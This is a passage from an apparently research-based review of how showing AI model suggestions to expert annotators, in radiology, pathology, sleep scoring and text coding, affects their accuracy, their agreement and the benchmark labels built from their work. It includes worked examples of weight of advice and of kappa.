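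There is little evidence for this inference, though it is reasonable, since a radiologist who has already formed an opinion may find it easier to reject a false mark. In the colon experiment, specificity fell by about the same amount with second reading (2.0 points) as with concurrent reading (2.7 points). The sleep scorers also accepted many false suggestions after first labelling on their own. The CAD experiments give more support to another reason for reading first, that it may help radiologists find more.

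### What carries over to labelling data

Of these results, the extra time that second reading takes is the most likely to apply to other labelling work. The gain in sensitivity is less certain to apply, because it depends on how often the expert and the model miss the same things.

Lesions are also much rarer than arousals. The Kobe patients had about four nodules each, while the nights in the sleep experiment had more than 200 arousals. In ordinary practice, most scans may contain nothing to find. Health Imaging reports that a model rechecked 5,585 head scans that radiologists had read as free of bleeding, and found 16 missed bleeds. Without the model, someone would have to reread about 350 scans for each missed bleed. A sleep scorer who rereads a single recording will probably find several missed arousals, so a second look without a model is much more realistic in sleep scoring.

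The relative harm of errors also differs between radiology and annotation. Radiologists accept extra false alarms because a missed cancer can kill, but a false label may harm a dataset as much as a missing one. If we weight the two errors equally in the colon experiment by setting W to 1, the net benefit of second reading falls from about 6 to about 1, and that of concurrent reading from about 3 to −3.5. Showing experts the same marks from the start would then make the labels slightly worse, although these estimates are as uncertain as the originals.

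Legal responsibility matters less in dataset work. Gleeson and colleagues point out that radiologists take full responsibility for their reports. The software's licence may also specify when they should open it. A team labelling data for research usually has more freedom, and can ask several people to label the same item and correct the labels later. A sleep clinic that reuses its patients' scores as training data is in between, because those scores first have to be good enough to guide treatment.

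At the speeds in Beyer's experiment, reading 10,000 scans would take about 761 hours with concurrent marks and 936 hours with second reading. A dataset team could use the 175 hours saved by concurrent marks to have another expert read about 2,100 of the scans without marks. The team could then measure how often the experts disagree and check whether the marks are influencing them, which may be more useful than a small gain in sensitivity.

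## Why do experts accept wrong suggestions or keep their own wrong labels?

A model's suggestions may influence an expert too much when they appear from the start, and too little when they appear only in a quality-control (QC) pass. Psychologists studied both problems long before current AI models existed, but mostly with lay people estimating things like ages or dates, so it is often unclear how much each of their explanations matters in expert labelling.

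### When the suggestion comes first

Anchoring affects how an expert judges the places they do look at. The traditional explanation is that people start from the number they have seen, move towards their own view and stop too soon. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Simmons (2018) attributes part of this to a reluctance to make changes that seem extreme. In one of seven studies, participants were less likely to move at least 6 units from the anchor when the largest change allowed was 6 than when it was 15, although the limit gave no information about the right answer. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues dispute the traditional explanation because they found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. Both papers accept that anchoring happens but disagree about its cause.

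Narrowed search differs from anchoring because the expert never looks at some places and so forms no judgement about them that the model could sway. In an extreme case, one scorer in Kraft and colleagues' experiment checked only the highlighted places. Experts who finish an unaided search first avoid this problem completely, but they can still be anchored because they see the model's answer before settling on a final label.

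An expert may also look at everything but think less about it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal et al., 2024) describes RisCanvi, a Catalan system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see the rating and then confirm or modify it, so they never have to form a view of their own. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove carelessness, because the officials may have good reasons to agree with most of the other ratings.

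### Radiologists who looked at the AI's marks first

All three mechanisms could have been at work in a study by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. When they had the AI, they had to examine its marks before the original images. The researchers had first shown them five examples of correct marks to build trust, and the radiologists didn't know that half of the scans contained at least one false mark.

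| Without AI → with AI | Novices | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found (sensitivity) | 0.69 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Patients correctly cleared (specificity) | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| Falsely marked places rated as certainly normal | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
| Seconds per scan | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

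The AI's correct marks helped the three novices, residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, more than the other readers, and its false marks also harmed them more. Their sensitivity rose significantly (p = 0.001), but their fall in specificity was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The third row is better evidence of harm because it covers exactly the places where the AI was wrong, and the novices' ratings changed significantly there (p = 0.002). They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these 30 readings, up from 9.

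The false marks affected confident judgments as well as doubtful ones. Most of the ratings that rose with AI were for places the same radiologist had confidently called normal without it. Some ratings might have changed anyway in the several weeks between readings, but chance alone would not explain why novices' ratings rose so much more than those of very experienced readers.

Some radiologists might act on a false mark without believing it. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted that an aneurysm was there. Better training in spotting the AI's mistakes would not prevent this, because they would already have spotted the mistake.

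All three groups read faster with AI, by 19% to 28%. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very few aneurysms, and they worried little about any it might have missed. Some said that having AI results encourages complacency. Kim and colleagues chose the scans for the software's correct and false marks, not for its misses, so the study can't show whether faster reading would have led anyone to overlook an unmarked aneurysm.

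### When the suggestion comes second

Judge-advisor experiments go back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). As its title suggests, advice can cue a judge who has not yet answered or conflict with an answer the judge has already given.

People who answer before seeing advice tend to benefit from it but give their own first opinion too much weight, according to Schultze (2019). One common explanation is that people know their own reasons but see only the advisor's conclusion. For example, a scorer may remember leaving a stretch of recording unmarked because the patient moved, but see only that the model highlighted it. People may also stick to an answer they have stated because changing it means admitting a mistake.

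People give advice less weight the further it is from their own answer. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces this idea to the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, who based it on older theories of attitude change. In experiments by Yaniv and Milyavsky, people gave an estimate, saw two, four or eight other opinions, and largely discounted those far from their own. The advice still helped them, but less than it could have.

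Experts are partly right to discount suggestions that differ greatly from their own labels. If an expert is usually close to the truth, a very different answer is more likely to be wrong than a similar one. But the expert also has the most to gain from a correction when the disagreement is large. An expert who accepts only small corrections will move the onset of an arousal by two seconds but ignore a suggestion that a whole cluster of arousals is missing.

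In a QC pass, the expert must also reopen finished work. Suppose a scorer disagrees with the model in 100 places and needs 30 seconds to reconsider each, which takes 50 minutes in total. If the model is right in 60 of those places, each correction takes 50 seconds, even if the scorer always recognises when the model is right. If it is right in only 20, each correction takes two and a half minutes. A scorer who expects the model to be right that rarely may sensibly skip most of the suggestions. The radiologists who rarely revised their answers in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment may have made a similar calculation, but the researchers did not measure the effort of reconsidering separately from reluctance to change an answer.

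However, answering first does not always make people ignore advice. In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), *Pushing away from representative advice*, found a "push-away" effect: people who saw typical advice before answering ended up further from it than people who answered first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* explains the effect in a task where people guessed ages from photographs. Those who saw the advice first treated it as a starting point and adjusted up or down from it, while those who guessed first and found the advice close to their guess felt reassured and followed it.

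The result was different when the advice was very bad, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw such advice before making their own estimate stayed too close to it and became less accurate. Showing a model's suggestions from the start may therefore do the most damage when they are badly wrong. But a trained scorer would probably recognise an absurd suggestion more easily than a lay person would recognise an implausible age.

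People may also be unaware of how much a model has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading a description, then again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading four actual reviews. Half saw the summary first, and half saw the reviews first. On a five-point scale, the summary moved opinions in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about as much influence in either position, so people having already made up their minds does not fully explain the smaller effect of late summaries.

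In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their opinions more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. Shopping opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy, but it suggests that asking experts whether a model influenced them is a poor way to find out.

### Measuring how far an answer moves

Researchers instead calculate the weight of advice:

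Weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The model's estimate is 50%, and the pathologist changes theirs to 36%. The weight is (36 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.30, so the pathologist moved 30% of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist kept the first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the model's. The weight is negative if the pathologist moves away from the model's estimate. It is undefined if the first estimate already equals the model's, because the formula would divide by zero.

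For a yes-or-no label, each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, so the average weight is the share of disagreements in which the expert switches labels. That share was 0.24 for the pathologists in Leiby and colleagues' study of stained tissue.

The formula can't be applied directly when the model assists from the start, because there is no first estimate. Suppose the model's estimate is 50% and the pathologist records 45%. The weight is 0.75 if the pathologist would have said 30% alone, but 0.17 if they would have said 44%. Asking for the unaided answer beforehand would provide the first estimate, but the pathologist would then be making a provisional label, which is a different arrangement.

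Researchers can get around this by giving different experts different advice. If experts who are told 40% answer 46% on average, and those who are told 60% answer 54%, a 20-point difference in advice produced an 8-point difference in answers, which is an average influence of 0.40. But at least one group must see a deliberately altered suggestion, which is acceptable in an experiment but not in a patient's diagnosis. Researchers can also ask the same experts to answer without advice in an earlier session, far enough in advance that they forget their answers.

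### Pathologists who estimated tumour cells twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with a model's answer on the screen. In each session, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The study tests assistance from the start, even though it has a first and a final estimate, because the experts had not just committed to an answer when the model's estimate appeared.

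The average weight was 0.51, or 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues calculated it with a variant of the formula that uses only the sizes of the differences and ignores their direction:

Weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This keeps every result between 0 and 1, but it can count a move away from the model as reliance on it. If the first estimate is 40%, the model's estimate is 60% and the final estimate is 30%, the original formula gives −0.50 and the variant gives 0.25. An expert who ignored the model but gave a slightly different answer two weeks later would also get a weight above 0.

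A second analysis is less vulnerable to this problem. It predicted the experts' final estimates from their first estimates, with a weight of 0.55, and the model's estimates, with a weight of 0.44. Some of the model's apparent influence may still come from experts looking at the images again. If an expert judges an image better the second time, the new estimate will tend to be closer to that of any reasonably accurate model, whether or not the expert used it. The experiment needed a group that estimated twice without the model to show how much the estimates would have moved anyway.

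A weight of about half is not excessive in itself. For two independent sources without a consistent bias, the most accurate weighted average gives the model this weight:

Best weight = (expert's typical error)² ÷ [(expert's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²]

If the expert and the model are equally accurate, the best weight for the expert to give the model's estimate is 0.50. If the expert is typically off by 15 points and the model by 10, the best weight is 15² ÷ (15² + 10²) = 0.69. But an expert's average weight can match the best weight even if the expert trusts the model equally on images where it is right and images where it is badly wrong. The pathologists gave inaccurate advice less weight, though it still shifted their estimates towards it.

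The model reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the model followed it to the wrong side. In only 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one with the model's help.

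Both results can hold because an estimate can get closer to the truth without crossing the threshold. If the true share is 40%, moving an estimate from 60% to 45% removes 15 points of error but leaves it above the 25% threshold. If the true share is 28%, moving from 30% to 22% adds only 4 points of error but crosses the threshold, which could lead to the wrong decision about the test. The model might therefore help a team that needs percentages but not one that needs yes-or-no labels.

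The countdown did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition. It may have made them more serious, since the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be confident. The 7% rate understates the risk when the model is wrong, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert had already been wrong alone.

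### Does expertise protect?

Experience seems to protect against accepting false suggestions. In the aneurysm study, false marks had no clear effect on the very experienced readers. Among the pathologists, reliance on the model fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so the expected reliance of someone with more than 15 years' experience was about 0.18 lower than that of someone with fewer than 5. *What have I just done?* describes similar evidence outside medicine, from around the introduction of the euro. Germans estimating prices were more susceptible to anchoring in euros while the currency was new to them, but more susceptible in marks a few months after the change.

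Experience offers only limited protection. More than half of the pathologists had over 15 years' experience, but the group still moved their answers about halfway toward the model's. Kraft and colleagues' experienced sleep scorers also accepted many false suggestions in the quality-control pass.

Experts are also more accurate themselves, so they have less to gain from the model and may be right to rely on it less. The formula for the best weight puts more weight on the same model for a novice than for a specialist, because the novice makes larger errors. But a specialist who ignores a model on principle will also miss its correct suggestions. We can't tell from either study whether experience protects against narrowed search, and the very experienced aneurysm readers cut their reading time by nearly a quarter.

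Confidence is a less reliable safeguard. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the model slightly less. But those who were more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with the model made them confident. An expert's confidence in an assisted label is therefore weak evidence that they checked it independently.

### Does a forced first answer improve accuracy?

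Interfaces can make people think before they follow advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs for this, called "cognitive forcing functions". One required an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, another made people wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The 199 online participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each pictured meal, and the simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

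| Share of correct answers | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI wrong | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| AI right (calculated from the rows above) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy barely changed. This is probably because accuracy rose by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but fell by about 5 when it was right (last row), and the AI was right three times as often. The designs therefore reduced reliance on good advice too, though by less than on bad advice.

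If the same gains and losses applied to other models, forced thought would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, it would lower accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The 5-point loss is an estimate from averages and could be partly due to chance, so the break-even point is uncertain. The calculation still shows why a better model weakens the case for making experts answer first.

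The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a short delay. Participants found these designs more complex. The half who most enjoyed demanding thought liked and trusted them less than the ordinary interfaces, even though that half benefited at least as much as the other participants.

Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of answering first more directly. In their first experiment, 150 people judged three criminal cases, and a fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in the last one. Among those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. This gap is weaker support for answering first than it looks, because it compares unaided answers with answers given after bad advice.

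When the answer-first group saw the wrong assessment and could respond to it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right abandoned their answer. Only 10 people in the whole group accepted the AI's verdict, while another 32 chose the middle option, "medium" probability of guilt. A wrong suggestion can therefore lead experts to abandon a correct label by making them unsure, even if it doesn't persuade them that the model is right.

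A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced much the same result. After seeing the AI's wrong assessments, 31.3% of the answer-first group and 29.5% of the others judged all three affected cases correctly. When the AI was right, people who saw its assessment first did better in the first experiment but not in the larger second one.

The experiments on guessing ages were more favourable to answering first. People who guessed before seeing advice were more accurate than those who saw it first, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no advice. One difference is that someone guessing an age can move part of the way towards good advice and still improve, while a scorer must either mark an arousal or leave it out. Advice from several models may be harder to resist. In *More Isn't Always Better*, where participants always answered first, strong agreement among AI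 advisors led participants to rely on them too much, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human answer first, the AI flag possible errors, and another person or a committee settle the disagreements. They did not test this, but it would address the problem of commitment, because the person deciding would have no earlier answer to defend. Yaniv (2012) suggests that people without an opinion of their own consider all the opinions they are given and look for the middle ground. Looking for the middle ground would suit a disputed tumour percentage better than a disputed arousal, where there is none and someone has to look at the recording again.

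## Does agreement after early suggestions mean better labels?

Two experts who follow the same wrong suggestion will agree. Teams that label data often treat high agreement as a sign of quality, because they can measure it without knowing the right answers. The chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement* warns that annotators must be reliable for their labels to be correct, but that reliability doesn't guarantee correctness. It adds that annotators must work independently, so that their agreement comes from a shared understanding of the guidelines. Annotators who all see the same model's suggestions from the start don't work independently.

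### Slips, shared standards and copied errors

Even without a model, agreement can rise because annotators make fewer random slips. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had pairs of trained students mark the grammar of 300 sentences from scratch. Two other students then each reviewed one version, without combining the two. Agreement between the versions rose from 88.3% to 90.3%, most likely because the reviewers removed mistakes.

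*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a similar rise in agreement when people revised answers to reasoning questions. On one task, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa rose from 0.685 to 0.731. However, people sometimes revised someone else's answer, so part of that rise may come from people adopting each other's views.

Annotators may also come to share a standard, as sleep scorers do when they train together. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training AI models, recommends that experts build one by labeling independently before any discussion and later reconciling only selected cases. Annotators might also learn a standard, including any mistakes in it, from a model that applies the guidelines consistently.

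Finally, annotators may copy the same errors from the model, which raises agreement but makes the labels worse. The interface can encourage this. In an experiment summarised in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), annotators corrected fewer suggested labels when they also had to supply the right value for each error they flagged. Those who were more sceptical of AI judged the suggestions more accurately.

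### How kappa can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose two experts judge 200 doubtful places in a sleep recording, and 100 of them are real arousals. Working alone, each expert is right about 80% of the places, equally often for real and false arousals, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right in 128 places, both wrong in 8, and disagree in the other 64. They therefore agree on 136 of 200 places, or 68%. Because each expert marks half of the places, chance alone would produce 50% agreement:

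Kappa = (0.68 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

Now suppose a model suggests an answer for every place and is right 70% of the time. Both experts accept its answer in the same 100 places and judge the other 100 as before. They agree on all of the first 100 and on 68 of the other 100. But 30 of the answers they accepted from the model are wrong. Overall agreement rises to 84% and kappa to 0.68, while each expert's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

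| | Kappa | Each expert's accuracy | Both experts wrong | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.36 | 80% | 8 places | 64 places |
| Working alone, half as many slips | 0.64 | 90% | 2 places | 36 places |
| Copying half the answers from a model that is 90% right | 0.68 | 85% | 14 places | 32 places |
| Copying half the answers from a model that is 70% right | 0.68 | 75% | 34 places | 32 places |

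Kappa is the same in the last two rows, although accuracy differs by ten percentage points. A team that knows only its kappa can't tell whether its experts are copying a good model or a poor one.

Copying also weakens the common safeguard of sending disagreements to a third expert, because the third expert never sees the errors that both experts copied. Suppose the third expert settles every disagreement correctly, so the only errors left are those where both experts were wrong. If the two worked alone, 8 errors remain and the final labels are 96% correct. If they copied from the weaker model, 34 remain and the labels are 83% correct. Copying from the stronger model made each expert more accurate, but it leaves 14 errors, so the final labels are 93% correct, which is worse than without a model. With either model, the third expert has half as many disagreements to settle, which could look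 like an improvement.

### Crowdworkers who labelled conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much suggestions change labels when the task is subjective. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, to identify themes in excerpts from recorded community conversations. One dataset came from New York discussions about vaccine decisions and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic, and had 20 possible labels. The other came from Boston discussions before the city's 2021 mayoral election, and had 41. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts per dataset, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

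Some participants labeled the New York excerpts without suggestions. Others saw a list of GPT-4's suggested labels below the excerpt, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or a form with the suggested labels already highlighted. The researchers also tested the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with the Boston excerpts.

On the New York excerpts, only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned were also chosen by a majority of unassisted participants. With its suggestions on the screen, that share was 81% to 87%, depending on the form. The share chosen by all five participants was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

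The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Without them, 4 of the 200 excerpts got the label for basing vaccine decisions on data, making it the rarest of the personal motives. With a plain list of suggestions, 19 excerpts got the label, and it tied for second most common.

Participants with suggestions did not work faster, but they reported understanding the New York task better and feeling more confident in their answers. Suggestions did not significantly change how often people failed simple comprehension checks, which was about 12% overall. The researchers had chosen check questions that nearly everyone agreed on, so the checks could show whether people were paying attention but not whether they judged difficult excerpts better.

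The new labels were not necessarily worse. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Agreement among unassisted crowdworkers was only low to medium in a preliminary test, so their majority vote is not a very reliable standard. The community workers who wrote the New York labels had also applied them to quotes from the conversations. Comparing both sets of crowd labels with theirs might have shown which set was better. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced than crowdworkers.

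### When assisted labels become the reference

Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels to score the models. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons, but GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels that people had made with GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The scores rise because the reference now contains some of the model's own mistakes. An example with 100 excerpts, each needing one label, shows how this happens:

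1. The model labels all 100 excerpts and gets 60 right.
2. Human reviewers see its labels. They keep the 60 correct ones and fix 20 of the 40 wrong ones.
3. The team adopts the reviewed labels as its reference labels, of which 80 are correct.
4. The team compares the model's original labels with the reference. They match on 80 excerpts: the 60 that the model got right and the 20 errors that the reviewers left in.

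The team would conclude that the model is 80% accurate, when it is 60% accurate. They could not distinguish it from a perfect model, which would also score 80% because it would differ from the reference on the 20 remaining errors.

Training a new model on these labels can make the problem worse. Reidsma and Carletta show in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning can tolerate a lot of disagreement between annotators if it looks like random noise. But if the disagreement has a pattern, the new model can learn it and appear more accurate than it is. Errors copied from a single model are likely to have such a pattern.

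Testing a different model from the one that made the suggestions may not solve this problem. Llama's F1 was 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as correct, but 0.44 when they used labels from crowd workers who had no AI help. The two models seem to label in some similar ways that people don't, so using labels made with GPT-4's help would probably raise Llama's score too.

This concern goes back to treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammar marked. As Berzak and colleagues recount, the builders of the Penn Treebank reported in 1993 that annotators agreed on 96.5% of word classes when they corrected a program's output, compared with 92.8% when they worked from scratch. The builders concluded that correcting the output also produced better labels. Berzak and colleagues later found that a grammar program scored 82% against labels people made from scratch,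 89% against corrected versions of its own output, and 84% against corrected versions of a rival program's output. Where the two kinds of labels differed, independent judges preferred those made from scratch about 57% to 64% of the time.

The choice between two sets of reference labels raised a similar problem in the sleep experiment by Kraft and colleagues, because the model had been trained on labels like the clinic's.

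### Experts labelling school plans and terrorist attacks

Experts also agree more with a model after seeing its suggestions. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked expert analysts to choose from 13 topics for each passage in 12 school improvement plans, documents in which head teachers set out their goals. The analysts worked alone, with a language model's suggestions, or with suggestions and a warning about anchoring.

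| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Model's precision against these labels | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model's recall against these labels | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The last two rows show the same pattern that Schroeder and colleagues found. The model's F1, calculated from average precision and recall, rises from 0.61 to 0.76 when the model is scored against assisted labels instead of unassisted ones. Warning analysts to be extra critical made almost no difference.

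The rise in kappa is less certain than it looks in the table, because it comes from only two pairs of analysts. With plain suggestions, one pair's kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the other's rose only from 0.65 to 0.69. With the warning, the first pair reached 0.79, but the second fell to 0.59, below its unassisted 0.65. The analysts also did their unassisted work first, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

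Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often analysts used any of the 13 topics, and take this as a sign that the analysts did not rely too heavily on the model. This is weak evidence, because analysts could use "attendance" equally often in both conditions but assign it to different passages. With only 12 plans, the estimates for several topics also can't rule out a change of ten percentage points.

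In the second expert study, coders could check many of the answers in news reports. For *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with the team behind the Global Terrorism Database. Trained coders, all with at least a master's degree, recorded nine details, including the country, target, weapon and number of people killed, for each of 212 sets of news reports about attacks. They worked either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o-mini. The study also examined the model's answers on their own.

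Coders agreed with each other more when they saw the model's suggestions. They adopted about 60% of the suggestions, from 40% for the exact location to 92% for the country. But coders who had not seen the suggestions also gave the same answer as the model in about 55% of cases, nearly as often as they matched each other. So the coders would probably have given many of the adopted answers anyway. The 60% and 55% figures come from different measures, so the five-point gap is not an estimate of how much the coders copied.

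Some of the extra agreement may come only from shared wording. Two coders who accept the suggestion "police vehicle" give identical answers, but working alone, one might have written "police car" and the other "patrol vehicle". Gu and colleagues also used measures that allow for differences in wording, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The model also made systematic mistakes that several coders could copy. Under the database's rules, an assassination with explosives counts as an assassination, but the model tended to call it a bombing. For an attack in Myanmar, it gave the region, but the experts preferred the village. Most of the models tested also often supplied an answer when the reports contained none. Two coders who accepted such answers would agree with each other but both be wrong. We can't tell how often this happened from the rise in agreement alone.

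### Agreeing on when and agreeing on what

Suggestions can increase agreement between annotators on one part of a task but not on another. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* separates these effects in a pilot study with 18 university-affiliated volunteers. Each labelled five surveillance videos with a model's pre-annotations and five others without. The researchers varied the order and the assignment of videos to balance out practice effects. Volunteers marked where events began and ended, said what was happening, and judged whether it was normal or abnormal.

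Agreement between pairs of volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67 with pre-annotations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Most of the change was in timing. For events that the researchers could match between volunteers, the spread of start times fell by about 27% and that of end times by about 42%. The labels for what was happening varied almost as much as before, going from 1.18 to 1.17 on a measure that is 0 when everyone chooses the same label. The same measure fell from 0.64 to 0.60 for the judgement of normal or abnormal.

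Volunteers also differed more in how many events they marked when they had pre-annotations, although they agreed more closely on when an event began. One person may have kept two suggested events separate while another merged them.

Edit records show that the volunteers changed most of the segments the model suggested. They moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50% and left only 24% unchanged. But they never deleted a suggestion, so they may have adjusted the model's division of the video instead of considering how they would have divided it themselves.

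The study's comparison with a human consensus is less informative than it looks. Agreement with the consensus was almost the same with pre-annotations (0.64) as without (0.63). But the consensus for each video combined all six people's annotations, including those made with pre-annotations. If the model influenced those annotations, it also influenced the consensus. A consensus of only the unassisted annotations would have been a better test.

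The same distinction matters for sleep scoring. Suggestions might make experts agree on exactly when an arousal begins without helping them agree on whether it is an arousal. A clinic that reports arousals per hour would gain little from agreement on start times.

### When disagreement is information

Beck distinguishes objective tasks, where the aim is to find the true label, from subjective ones, where disagreement between annotators can be informative. Coders can usually find the country of a terrorist attack in the reports, and if suggestions help them label it correctly more often, greater agreement is an improvement. But whether a remark about vaccines expresses mistrust can depend on the listener, so a dataset in which everyone agrees may omit real differences in how people understand such remarks.

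Researchers can investigate a disagreement by asking the same annotators to label the item again later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) suggests that if annotators repeat their own earlier answers but differ from each other, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. The second round must be unassisted. Otherwise, annotators may seem consistent only because they accepted the same suggestion twice.

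Tests based on agreement can also favour majority views. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely did. If annotators then saw suggestions from a model that had passed, the smaller group's view could become even rarer.

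Differences between people can be useful even when a team wants a single answer. Before labelling the school plans, the analysts in Akter and colleagues' study listed possible topics. The two who worked alone found 15. The two who first saw the model's list of 8 also listed 8, and the two who saw it with a warning listed 11. After comparing all the lists, the whole group settled on 13 topics, including 5 that the model's list lacked, such as attendance. With two people per group, the differences in length could be due to chance, but the final discussion benefited from ideas that did not come from the model.

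Arousal scoring falls between the two kinds of task. It has written rules, but experienced scorers often apply them differently. A clinic needs one count per patient, so it has to settle on a standard. A research team could instead record the share of experts who marked each place. That share is informative only if the experts worked without suggestions. Otherwise, a place that nine out of ten marked might be an obvious arousal or a doubtful one that the model had highlighted for all of them.

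### Checking with an unassisted sample

To tell whether agreement means better labels, a team needs a random sample of items that at least two experts label independently without seeing the model's output. The sample must include items that the model did not flag, or it will miss errors that both the model and the annotators overlooked. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which describes how people corrected a language benchmark with models' help, suggests a random check of unflagged items for this reason. It also suggests a second review without the model's highlights, to estimate how much they anchor reviewers.

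Other experts of similar ability then label the same items with suggestions. Someone who cannot see which labels were assisted settles the differences using the original recording or text, without the model, and these decisions serve as the reference for both groups. On subjective tasks, the team should compare the full spread of answers instead of forcing one correct label on each item.

The most useful comparison is on the items the model got wrong. Suppose the sample has 200 items and the model is wrong on 40. If unassisted experts make the model's mistake on 8 of those (20%) and assisted experts on 16 (40%), the assisted experts probably copied some of the mistakes. With one answer per item in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 20 points, so the sample is only just large enough to detect it. With 800 items, the margin falls to about 10 points. The team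 should also check how many more correct labels the assisted experts found, because a large gain may justify some copying.

Switching the suggestions off again helps to separate copying from a learned standard:

| Why agreement rose | Model's errors with suggestions | Agreement on new items without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions prevented slips | Experts repeat few of them | Falls back |
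| Experts learned the model's standard | Experts repeat those that follow from the standard | Stays higher |
| Experts copied the model | Experts repeat many of them | Falls back |

If possible, the experts should label the unassisted sample before they start working with the model, because the model can influence even their later unaided labels, as it may have in the sleep experiment.

A quick comparison of labelling with and without a model's suggestions can be misleading. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, then labelled without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team had them check the model's labels from then on. But the annotators had already worked with the model's labels before they labelled without them, and agreement alone does not show whether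 either set of labels was right.

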